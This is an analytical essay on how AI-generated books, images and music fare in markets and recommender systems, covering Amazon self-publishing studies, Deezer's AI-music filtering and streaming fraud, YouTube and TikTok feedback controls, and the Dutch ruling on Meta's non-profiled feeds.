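Readers can also benefit from a source whose books vary little in quality if those books cover many subjects. Someone visiting a small town may be glad of a mediocre guide if nobody has written a good one. This is the strongest part of Kommers and colleagues' defence of slop. It may help explain why the travel category grew so much, though nobody has checked whether the new guides cover new places.

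### Self-published novels and dilution

Average usage can hide what happens to authors in a particular market. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, mostly romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction. They ran the full texts through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched the books to daily sales estimates from one of the five largest publishers. They probably found less AI than Reimers and Waldfogel because they sampled only fiction, and only books that had sold at least occasionally.

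Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales in their first 90 days. Books with no AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and 71.7% of sales. On average, an AI-heavy book sold about half as many copies as a book with no AI text. Readers favoured the human books, though human authors may also have done more to bring their books to readers' attention.

But as with biased mutation, what spreads depends on how many variants there are as well as on how well each one does. If AI-heavy books continued to sell half as well per title as books with no AI text but became twice as numerous, the two kinds would sell about equally in total. AI-heavy books' share of the sample's sales rose from almost none in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, when books with smaller amounts of AI text accounted for another 19%.

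A few AI-heavy books also sold very well. The best-selling one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in about $643,000 before Amazon's commission. These successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI books vary little, although the study doesn't show how much work people put into directing or rewriting them.

The researchers also searched successful books for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Among the 200 top earners of each kind, these phrases made up 41.6% of the words in AI-heavy books and 37.2% in books with no AI text. In 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the figure was 19.1%. Most of the gap between AI-heavy top earners and prize books also exists for human-written top earners, so it has more to do with the kind of fiction than with AI.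 Some of the matching phrases may come from other AI books, since Google Books includes AI writing.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the flood diluted the market, meaning that the number of books grew faster than the money readers spent on them. The catalogue in their sample grew 38.3-fold over the study, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the catalogue is a running total that starts with the first quarter's releases, while revenue is counted quarter by quarter. Even without any AI, if authors released the same number of books every quarter and each book sold only in the quarter it came out, the catalogue would be 13 times its original size after 13 quarters and revenue wouldn't have grown.

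The fixed 90-day window gives better evidence because it compares books at the same age. Revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. For books with no AI text, it was lower in seven, so weak AI books pulling down the average can't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived last and was least common. Revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35% in that genre.

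The study is observational, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations. They argue that a decline across the whole market would have affected fantasy and horror as well. But one exception among eight genres is weak evidence, and a surge of interest in fantasy unrelated to AI could have raised its sales. They also found that books with no AI text held 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the least AI and 63% in those with the most. Some of that difference would appear even if readers chose at random, because AI books would take more places in a genre where there were more of them.

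### Authors who publish more and earn less per book

Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books haven't displaced established authors, which seems to conflict with the claim that AI books dilute the market. In their data, output from authors whose first book appeared between 2010 and 2022 was stable until mid-2023 and then rose. In the later abstract, they add that the number of books these authors released without AI also stayed stable.

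Both findings can be true, because one concerns how many books authors publish and the other how much each book earns. If an author releases two novels one year that earn $5,000 each, and three the next year that earn $3,000 each, she has published more but earned $1,000 less, and that loss wouldn't show up in a count of her releases. Falling earnings per book might even be the reason she writes faster.

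The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel measured ratings across all of Amazon's categories, including traditionally published books, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue for self-published novels. Self-published novelists may be unusually exposed to competition from AI books because many of their readers want frequent new books of a familiar kind. Many of these readers also belong to Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets them borrow any number of the included books for a fixed monthly fee. Books with no AI text have a larger share of sales than AI-heavy ones, but their lead is 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books are in the subscription.

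The dilution evidence is hard to interpret because the group of books with no AI text changes as authors adopt AI. If the most successful authors had switched, the average revenue of the remaining books would have fallen even without competition from AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to switch, which should have raised that average. If the same is true of these novelists, the real decline may be larger than it appears.

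Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample begins in 2023 and counts each pen name as a separate author. A better test would follow the same authors' total income from before 2023, in genres with more and less AI. The researchers acknowledge that readers may benefit from greater variety and lower prices, so the overall effect on welfare is unclear.

Dilution matters to the selection argument because it harms people who didn't choose the AI books, and because it may eventually leave readers with less to choose from, if authors who earn less stop writing. Established authors' output has stayed stable, which suggests that this reduction in choice hasn't happened yet.

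### A market where some images had to be human-made

A policy change in the market for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, came closer to an experiment. In December 2022, one of the largest platforms began accepting AI images but still banned them for pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. Changes that affected the whole industry should have shown up in both groups, so Goldberg and Lam attribute the difference between the groups to AI.

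After the change, the number of active artists in the ordinary markets rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%. Sales rose by 39%, so the larger selection didn't put customers off. The number of artists working without AI fell by about 23%, and sales of their images fell substantially. In small niche markets, production switched almost entirely to AI.

Goldberg and Lam also report that variety rose by 28% to 35%, measured by how far each new image was from the average image for the same search term before AI. This measures novelty more than diversity, because a thousand nearly identical AI images would score highly if they all looked different from the older ones. The increase in sales is better evidence that customers found something they wanted.

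The evidence of crowding-out is more convincing here than in the book study because there was a comparison group. The estimate may still be too large, since an artist who switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing branded shoes would count as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Unlike readers, the buyers need a picture for a particular article or advertisement, and often one that nobody has used before.

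In Goldberg and Lam's theoretical model, buyers search at random and searching takes effort, as it did for the reader opening previews. Extra images can shrink the market if they are bad enough to drive buyers away. That didn't happen on this platform, but the platform had made searching easier by having staff screen images for quality and repetition, requiring artists to label their AI images, and letting buyers filter them. Amazon's readers have much less help in telling AI books from others.

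### What Amazon decides before readers choose

Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell customers. Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, compared the live rule with archived copies and found no change since September 2023 (*95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023*, 2026). None of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample had a disclosure saying whether they contained AI text.

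Readers can therefore reject a book they dislike, but they can't easily avoid AI books in general. Nobody knows how labeling AI books would change their sales, so the premise that people don't care who made a work remains largely untested on Amazon. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that secrecy gives AI books an advantage, but they have no data to test this. Amazon could find out by showing labels to only some customers.

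Amazon has acted more directly on the number of books. In September 2023 it limited authors to three new titles a day, although it said it hadn't seen a spike in publishing, according to Publishers Weekly. It later changed the limit to ten a week. *AI-Assisted Writing* (Krass) describes a seller named Bill Johns who has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on Amazon and tries to reach the weekly limit, although some have never sold a copy. In September 2026 Amazon cut the limit again, to two titles a week in each format (Holloway 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*).

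An author at the limit can now release 104 ebooks a year, compared with about 1,100 under the first rule. Few people write that many, so the cap mostly affects sellers like Johns. Their books make searching harder but often attract few readers. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, one author's 456 titles had received 37 ratings in total.

The cap probably does less to limit dilution. The most prolific authors of AI-heavy novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample released dozens of books a year, which the cap still allows, and some of them sold well. The top-earning author name for such novels made $1.7 million in a year from eight titles, which would take four weeks to upload under the cap.

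## What Deezer filters before anyone listens

Amazon sells AI books without telling readers which ones they are. Deezer, a French music-streaming service, labels the AI music it detects and keeps it out of its recommendations. It also publishes figures on how much AI music arrives and how much of it people play. Those figures seem like a good way to find out whether listeners reject AI songs.

The figures come from a program that Deezer has run since January 2025. It looks for faint traces that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, and it flags only songs made entirely by AI. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) puts the starting level at about 10,000 tracks a day. Deezer (2025) reported 50,000 in November 2025, Deezer (2026) reported 60,000 in January 2026, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026)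 reported nearly 90,000 for June. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | just over 50% at its peak | about 90,000 |

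Total uploads nearly doubled in 17 months, and AI accounts for almost all of the increase. Better detection can't explain the higher total, because it would only move tracks from the last column to the first. People who make music without AI generators seem to be uploading about as much as before, just as established authors on Amazon kept releasing books.

Deezer received 75,000 AI tracks on one day in April. At three minutes each, they would take 156 days to play without stopping. If tracks kept arriving at the same rate, Deezer would by then have received enough AI music to play for another 67 years.

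### From 120 million songs to thirty

Nobody could compare even one day's new tracks, so listeners depend on tools to shorten the list. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) describes several of these, including personalised playlists, next-song recommendations and endless radio.

Recommenders usually narrow a catalogue in steps. The example below starts with the size of Deezer's catalogue, as given in Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026). The other numbers are invented to show the scale.

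1. **Retrieval.** A fast program picks 1,000 candidates from 120 million songs, mostly by finding what people with a similar listening history play.
2. **Ranking.** A slower program predicts how likely the listener is to finish or save each candidate, and keeps the best 100.
3. **Final list.** A set of rules cuts the 100 to 30. It might allow only two songs by one artist, for example, and reserve a few places for new releases.
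4. **Listening.** The listener plays some of the 30, skips others and saves one.

Counting halvings gives a rough measure of how much the software and the listener each decide. Cutting 120 million songs to 30 takes about 22 halvings, and picking one song out of 30 takes about five. The listener's taste influences the first 22 halvings, but only as software has inferred it from her past plays. If no list ever offered her free jazz, those plays probably give no sign that she would like it.

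At the retrieval step, a program that relies on other people's plays has no data on a song that arrived yesterday. Human musicians face this problem too. Editors can help by putting a new song on a playlist.

Deezer leaves the songs it flags as AI-generated out of both its editors' playlists and its algorithmic recommendations. A flagged song therefore can't reach the final list, even if the ranking program would have put it first. The song stays on the service, so listeners can still search for it, follow a link to it or import it in a playlist from another service. Deezer is an agenda setter, though a milder one than a superintendent who can keep a proposal off the ballot.

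Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At June's volumes, that would mean about 180 undetected AI tracks a day and at most nine human tracks wrongly shut out. These are the company's own figures, and accuracy could be lower for tracks from a generator new to the detector.

### Streams without listeners

Fully AI-generated music accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and many of those streams aren't real listening. Deezer classed up to 85% of streams of this music in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue.

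Streaming fraud pays because services typically pay royalties from a shared pool of money. Spotify divides royalties by each rights holder's share of all streams rather than paying a fixed sum per play (Dagens PS, *Svenska artister och AI-fuskare tvingas dela på Spotify-pengar*, 2026), so a fake stream that gets through takes money from the other rights holders.

Dagens PS, a Swedish business site, also describes the case of Michael Smith, whom an American court sentenced to 18 months in prison in October 2026. Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. According to prosecutors, they streamed his music 80.9 million times on YouTube Music in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million streams for Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that he used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

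A fraudster needs that many songs to avoid attention. Eighty million plays a month of one unknown song would look suspicious, but if Smith spread them over 200,000 songs, each would get only about 400. AI generators make such a catalogue cheap to produce. So a large share of AI-generated uploads may have nothing to do with what their makers think an audience wants, and Deezer believes fraud is their main purpose.

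This kind of fraud undermines the premise that humans still do the picking, because bots can push a song up a most-played list without any person having chosen it. It also harms artists who had no say in it. Dagens PS applied Deezer's percentages to the nearly 2 billion kronor that Swedish artists generated on Spotify in 2025 and estimated that fake AI streams accounted for 17 to 51 million kronor. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that Spotify has the same problem as Deezer and catches none of it.

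Most fraudulent streams on Deezer are of music that isn't AI-generated, though. If 85% of streams of AI music are fake, those fake streams make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, or roughly a tenth to a third of the 8% that Deezer considers fraudulent.

Excluding fake streams, genuine listening to AI music accounts for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. This estimate combines a 2026 share of streams with a 2025 fraud rate of "up to 85%", so genuine listening could be higher. The November 2025 figures, a 0.5% share of streams with up to 70% of them fraudulent, also give 0.15%.

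### Taste or filtering

Deezer's low listening figures for AI music may not mean that listeners heard it and turned it down, because Deezer filters some of it first. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the future of creative work, treats the figures as audience behaviour and compares them with what has happened in elite chess. Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about demand would lead to the same interpretation, since uploads of AI music grew ninefold while genuine listening stayed tiny.

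Deezer instead says AI music gets a low share of streams because the company excludes the songs from recommendations and playlists, "drastically limiting their organic reach". But Deezer has an interest in crediting its own measures, and it hasn't shown what would happen without them.

The stream share alone can't settle this, because the odds formula for biased mutation applies to streams too:

**odds that a stream is of an AI song = (AI songs offered / other songs offered) × (chance of playing an offered AI song / chance of playing another offered song)**

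Suppose genuine AI listening is 0.3% of all genuine streams. Each row of this table would produce exactly that share.

| AI share of the songs people come across | Chance of playing an AI song, compared with another song |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% as high |
| 10% | 3% as high |
| 1% | 30% as high |
| 0.3% | the same |
| 0.1% | three times as high |

Listeners strongly dislike AI music in the first row and much prefer it in the last. AI songs make up half of uploads, but they must make up a far smaller share of what people come across, because Deezer keeps them out of its lists. Listeners' actual preference is therefore probably closer to the lower rows than the upload figures suggest. Finding the right row would require Deezer to report how often listeners see an AI song and how often they then play it.

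Deezer also says that most AI tracks are never streamed, but this is weak evidence that listeners rejected them, because songs are normally ignored, whoever made them. On Spotify, tens of millions of songs get fewer than 1,000 streams a year, and together they account for about 0.5% of listening.

In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, along with AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months. When Deezer hides a song, few people find it, and Deezer may then delete it because nobody played it. Listeners lose little if the song is one of thousands of near-copies. But the same rule would also delete a good song that Deezer never offered them, and the records would look as if the audience had rejected it.

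Listeners would probably still reject some AI music without any filter, since Amazon allows AI books and its readers mostly passed over them. But Amazon's recommendations and bestseller lists affect what readers see, so that result, like Deezer's, reflects exposure as well as taste.

A trial would answer the question much better. Deezer could allow AI songs into the recommendations of a small random group of listeners and label the songs for only half the group. If the group skipped AI songs no more often than other songs, the filter would explain most of the low share. Comparing the two halves would show how much the label matters.

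### AI acts that services did recommend

Other services have let AI music into their recommendations, and some of it found an audience. In the summer of 2025 The Velvet Sundown, a generative AI project posing as a human band, drew millions of streams on Spotify within weeks. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) notes that its songs appeared in users' Discover Weekly, a personalised Spotify playlist, and in third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Listeners seem to have come across the songs in playlists they already used, and enough of them kept listening to produce those streams.

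That November, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an act whose voice, instruments and image were all AI-generated, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads, according to the German broadcaster DW. Few people buy downloads any more, so a fairly small number of buyers can send a song to the top of such a chart. But Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) put the act's audience at about 700,000 monthly listeners almost a year later. The Velvet Sundown still had more than 100,000, well after the press had exposed it.

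The biggest hit so far is "Rubberz", a synth-pop song that the rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* calls it the first fully AI-generated track on the Billboard Hot 100, America's main singles chart, where it peaked at number 58. Many listeners suspected AI from the start, but that evidently didn't stop people from playing the song. Flexin denied using AI for months before admitting it.

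"Rubberz" isn't a clean test of taste either. Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce* points out that Flexin already had a following as a member of Shoreline Mafia, and that he released the song through Empire, an increasingly influential label. An unknown uploader with the same recording might have found no audience.

These cases show that a substantial audience will play AI songs when it comes across them. They can't show how often that happens, because AI songs that services recommend and everyone skips don't get press coverage. The charts are also becoming a worse guide, since some compilers now leave AI songs out. An AI song topped Spotify's Swedish list in January 2026, but the official Swedish chart had removed it. *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar rule in Australia.

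Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel, who also co-wrote the Amazon study, found in *Platforms, power, and promotion* (2021) that a place on a major Spotify playlist substantially raised a song's streams. Their data came from before AI bands reached the service. If the same holds for AI songs, keeping them off every playlist must lower their share, although the effect could be larger or smaller for songs that people like less to begin with.

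Placement doesn't always have that effect. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot's promotion swayed people, but a better place in the search results hardly did. A playlist is probably closer to the chatbot, because the next song starts unless the listener does something. A song can therefore count as a play even if she isn't paying attention.

Spotify has since begun to filter too, and its approach fits the selection argument better than Deezer's because listeners' own behaviour shaped the filter. It studied which songs users "were skipping, ignoring or telling us they didn't want to hear", and found that these were often what it calls slop and spam. In 2026 it removed 50 million such tracks from recommendations.

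But the filter also uses upload patterns, descriptive data and the output of AI detectors, so Spotify can remove a song that resembles ones people skipped, even if nobody has heard it. Spotify says complaints about such songs in recommendations fell markedly afterwards. Complaints would have fallen even if the filter were inaccurate, because listeners don't complain about songs they never hear.

Spotify has said it would rather target spam and impersonation than filter songs by how people made them. Its new "AI Persona" label covers virtual artists, which isn't the same category as AI music, but the label has a similar effect to Deezer's rule. According to bzh.life's *Spotify прибрав із рекомендацій понад 50 мільйонів ШІ-треків* (2026), Spotify leaves these profiles out of its recommendations by default, with exceptions such as for listeners who follow them. Spotify therefore contrasted more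 clearly with Deezer in 2025 than it does now.

### What listeners know they are playing

Listeners can reject AI music on principle only if they can recognise it. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and said whether each one was. Deezer reports that 97% failed, and many articles have repeated the figure as the share of people who can't tell AI music from human music.

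Deezer doesn't give the scoring rule, but if passing meant getting all three tracks right, about 12.5% of people guessing at random would have passed. Only 3% of participants passed, so most weren't guessing. They probably leaned toward thinking that a convincing song must be human, which was nearly always true a few years earlier. Three tracks are also too few to show how well people recognise AI music in general, since a more obvious pair of AI songs could have given a very different number.

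The second survey, in November 2026, asked people about their own collections. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, "but 57% of people actually do". The two percentages describe different people. The 74% comes from Ipsos's sample of 6,672 streaming users, while the 57% comes from Deezer's data on more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and were not asked what they believed.

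If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI music without realising it, because 74% and 57% add up to 131%. But people who change services may not be typical. They may have larger libraries, or they may have left a rival because they disliked its AI music.

The 57% also counts anyone with a single AI track. If every library held 500 songs and each song was equally likely to be AI, an AI share of only 0.17% of all saved songs, or about one in 600, would be enough for 57% of people to have at least one. With 200 songs per library, the share would be 0.42%. The true share would be higher if some people collect AI songs and others have none. Still, the finding is consistent with AI songs reaching most people but making up a small part of what they keep. False alarms could also add a few points, since a detector that wrongly flags one human song in 10,000 would flag at least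 one song in about 5% of 500-song libraries.

These findings bear on whether people's choices serve them, because many listeners say they care who made a song. In the 2026 survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a platform recommends fully AI-generated music, and Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026) reports that 43% would skip such music without listening. Some answers conflict, though, because 61% in the same survey said they would listen at least once out of curiosity, so at least 4% claimed they would do both.

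A defender of the selection argument can say that unlabelled listening is the fairest test, because people judge the song by its sound. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, gave this some support when he told Reuters that listeners replay AI songs "like any normal song if they like them" (*Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, The Straits Times). But he added that they form much weaker attachments to AI artists, so some of what people value in music seems to depend on who they think made it.

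That suggests people choose music by more than its sound. A vegetarian may enjoy a soup made with beef stock, but it still isn't what she wanted. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found that people's attitudes toward AI influenced how much they liked the music and the emotions they reported. If so, a label may change the experience as well as the decision to press play. Its effect on that decision is less certain than some writers claim. *Dream machine* says people in Deezer's 2025 study became much less willing to engage with a track once they learned that AI had made it, but Deezer's announcement describes no such test and reports only what people said they would do.

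Without labels, the 43% therefore can't act on a preference they say they have. Deezer's label lets them act on it, and its recommendation rule applies that preference to everyone, including listeners who are curious about AI music or don't mind it. The survey gives Deezer some reason to do this, though only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter AI music out.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these numbers. It has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and the industry has more reason to buy it if it believes there is a lot of fraudulent music that listeners can't recognise as AI-generated. The figures may still be right, but nearly all of them come from Deezer's own software and announcements, so an independent check would be more useful than another announcement.

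The sale also means that many organisations may come to use the same program to decide what counts as AI music. Billboard already uses it to identify the AI songs on its charts, and Deezer has tested it with Sacem, the French organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. If several services adopted the detector and the same rule, a musician whose album it wrongly flagged could disappear from all their recommendations at once, and her listeners would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

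## Feed settings, defaults and the option to leave

Listeners who dislike what a service offers can leave or say what should change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

When customers leave, a supplier can see from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what. Customers also need somewhere better to go, much as Oregon's voters needed a decent fallback before they could safely refuse a budget. Hirschman pointed out that even having many rivals may not help. If they all get worse in the same way, each gains customers who have left another, so sales hold steady and no manager notices a problem. He also worried that exit weakens voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave.

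Scrolling past a video in a short-video feed is a very small form of exit. Suppose 10% of viewers object to AI-generated videos and skip every one, while everyone else skips 60% of all videos for various reasons. A viewer who skips one AI video has only a 16% chance of being an objector, but one who skips ten in a row has a 95% chance.

Skips can add up to a clear signal, which supports the selection argument, but only if the software sorts videos by whether AI made them. If it sorts them by subject, a viewer who skips ten AI-made videos might seem to dislike history, cats and cooking, whereas she could have explained in one sentence that she was avoiding AI.

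### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube lets viewers give feedback on its recommendations through buttons such as "Dislike", "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". In *Does this button work?*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, describes its 2022 experiment on these buttons. Volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop recommending" button on videos. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing.

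Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 participants between December 2021 and June 2022. Research assistants compared videos that participants had rejected with videos YouTube later recommended to the same people, and classed a recommendation as bad if it resembled a rejected one. According to Tubefilter (2022), 39% of the assessed recommendations in the control group were bad, compared with 22% among people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel". The 39% doesn't apply to YouTube as a whole, because for most of the assessment period the researchers picked pairs to cover a wide range of predicted probabilities of being bad, rather than at random.

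MIT Technology Review (2022) summarizes the pattern by noting that tools that gave YouTube an instruction worked better than those that only expressed a feeling. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason not to treat one click as a ban on a subject, but it doesn't explain why people who want to ban a subject from their own feeds have no button for it.

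*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a very different result for one of the buttons. In August 2022, Liu, Wu and Resnick ran 139 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on a political or religious topic and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic. The table compares the two studies, and its last column gives the average fall in the topic's share of the homepage.

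| Feedback | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective button in the Mozilla study and the most effective in the study that used automated accounts. Persistence is probably one reason. The automated accounts pressed it whenever the topic appeared, for 40 rounds, while the Mozilla participants who rejected anything rejected about five videos each over several months. The automated accounts also watched nothing in between, whereas people go on watching, and some of what they watch may resemble what they rejected.

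The buttons' effect also depends on where recommendations appear. Mozilla's data included the list YouTube shows beside a video, and Liu and colleagues found that none of the buttons had a significant effect on that list.

Liu and colleagues criticise Mozilla's experiment because participants could watch similar videos or press YouTube's own buttons during it. Random assignment should have spread those habits evenly across the groups, so they are better seen as part of ordinary use. The automated accounts show that "Not interested" can nearly clear a topic from the homepage, although each figure comes from only five accounts per topic. Mozilla's experiment shows how little the button does for people who use it occasionally.

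"Don't recommend channel" removed the channels that the automated accounts had rejected, but by the end, other channels on the same topic still made up between 16% and 24% of the accounts' homepages. The button records which channel a viewer doesn't want, but not why.

Feedback controls also can't help people who don't know about them. In a survey of American YouTube users that accompanied the audit, 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" button and about 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested", 83% had used it.

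### Telling TikTok to stop

TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch each video, so a viewer affects her feed whether she means to or not. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when she changes her mind. They ran the app on simulated phones and copied one account's viewing history to others, so that they could treat otherwise identical accounts differently.

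Each original account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching every one on its topic and skipping the rest. That topic made up 38% to 45% of the 200 videos. In the feeds of accounts that had searched for nothing and skipped everything, 8.5% of videos were about cooking, and fitness and sports betting made up 1.5% each.

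In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not clearly different from that of an account with no history. The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before pressing it. Pressing the button outweighed the watching, which is good evidence that TikTok gives some weight to what people say as well as to what they do.

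Across 15 longer runs, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the rest. But TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the screen, where many people wouldn't look for it.

To test how long the effect lasted, the researchers also had some accounts go back to watching the topic after 200 videos of showing disinterest. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped it, and in five for accounts that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse" and suggest that later behaviour can override people's explicit feedback.

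This is less clearly a fault. These accounts stopped pressing the button and went back to watching every video on the topic. A person who does that may have changed her mind, or she may be trying to give up betting and failing. A recommender can't distinguish the two from viewing time. It could if TikTok let her say "don't show me betting, even if I watch it", which is a preference about her own future choices. If a choice serves people when they endorse it, this kind of instruction matters most.

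### A choice that kept resetting

A default is the setting that applies when a person does nothing. On Facebook and Instagram, the default is a feed based on profiling, which uses data about a person, such as what she has watched, to predict what will interest her. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one alternative that doesn't use profiling (Article 38). Platforms must also let people select and change their option through a "directly and easily accessible" control (Article 27).

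Meta, which owns both services, had such an option. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued in September 2025, a few weeks before a Dutch election, because the option was hard to find and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom (2025) argued that people need to control what appears in their feeds to take part in public debate.

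On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the judges didn't accept that moving between sections of an app is a deliberate decision to return to profiling. They held that making people choose "again and again" leads to choice fatigue and infringes their autonomy. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice 3,650 times a year.

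The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed when they switch sections or close the app, and to make the option easy to find, including in Reels, the short-video section. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri concludes that Meta didn't intend to comply. That may be unfair, because lawyers routinely make incompatible arguments in case one fails. Meta did make the changes on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline. About 4% of its users didn't get them until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs.

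Meta also appealed, but a day before the hearing it withdrew every objection except procedural ones, chiefly that the case hadn't been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but not their findings of fact. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get the old design back.

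The ruling protects only people who have already chosen a different feed. People who do nothing still get the profiled feed. News reports sometimes gave the impression that the court had changed the default. Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*, for example, describes an obligation to offer "a default news feed option" without a personal algorithm.

### How much defaults matter

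*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and estimated that making an option the default raises its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 75%. Results varied a lot, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding that people moved away from the default.

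Averages like this one may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. After they adjusted for this bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to less than 52%. The evidence was inconclusive, though, for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

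Neither number applies directly to social media. Many of the studies concern a decision that people make once, while a feed's default applies every time they open the app. The old version of Meta's apps also undid people's choices after they had made them, which an ordinary default doesn't do.

The Dutch case could provide much better evidence. Meta could compare the share of users who had the feed without profiling before and after January 2026 in the Netherlands and in Belgium, where the old design remained. If the Dutch share rose sharply, the resets and hidden menus had been keeping people from the feed they preferred. If it barely moved, either most people prefer the profiled feed or they are still accepting the default.

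Meta's accidental delay for 4% of users could help too, if it affected users more or less at random, because two groups in one country would have had different designs for about ten weeks.

It isn't yet clear whether people switched. When the ruling came out, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) asked whether they would, and Fabbri was still asking in July 2026. In August 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, invited bids for research into how often people use such settings.

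### Settings for AI content

Pinterest added a control over AI images in October 2025. PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds* explains that it is under "refine your recommendations" in the settings menu and that it began with four categories: beauty, art, fashion and home decor. Social Media Today adds that people can ask not to see AI images in a particular category, and that the control affects only images Pinterest's software has identified as AI-generated.

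TikTok (2025) announced a test of a similar control in November 2025. The control is part of "Manage topics", where people can choose to see more or less of subjects such as dance and sports. They can use it to ask for more AI-generated content as well as less, for example if they enjoy AI-generated history videos. TikTok (2026) still described it as a test in March 2026.

In both cases AI content stays in the feed unless someone acts. Spotify and Deezer keep much of the AI music they identify out of recommendations unless someone seeks it out. People have a choice under either arrangement, but if many never open the settings, the two will produce very different audiences for AI work.

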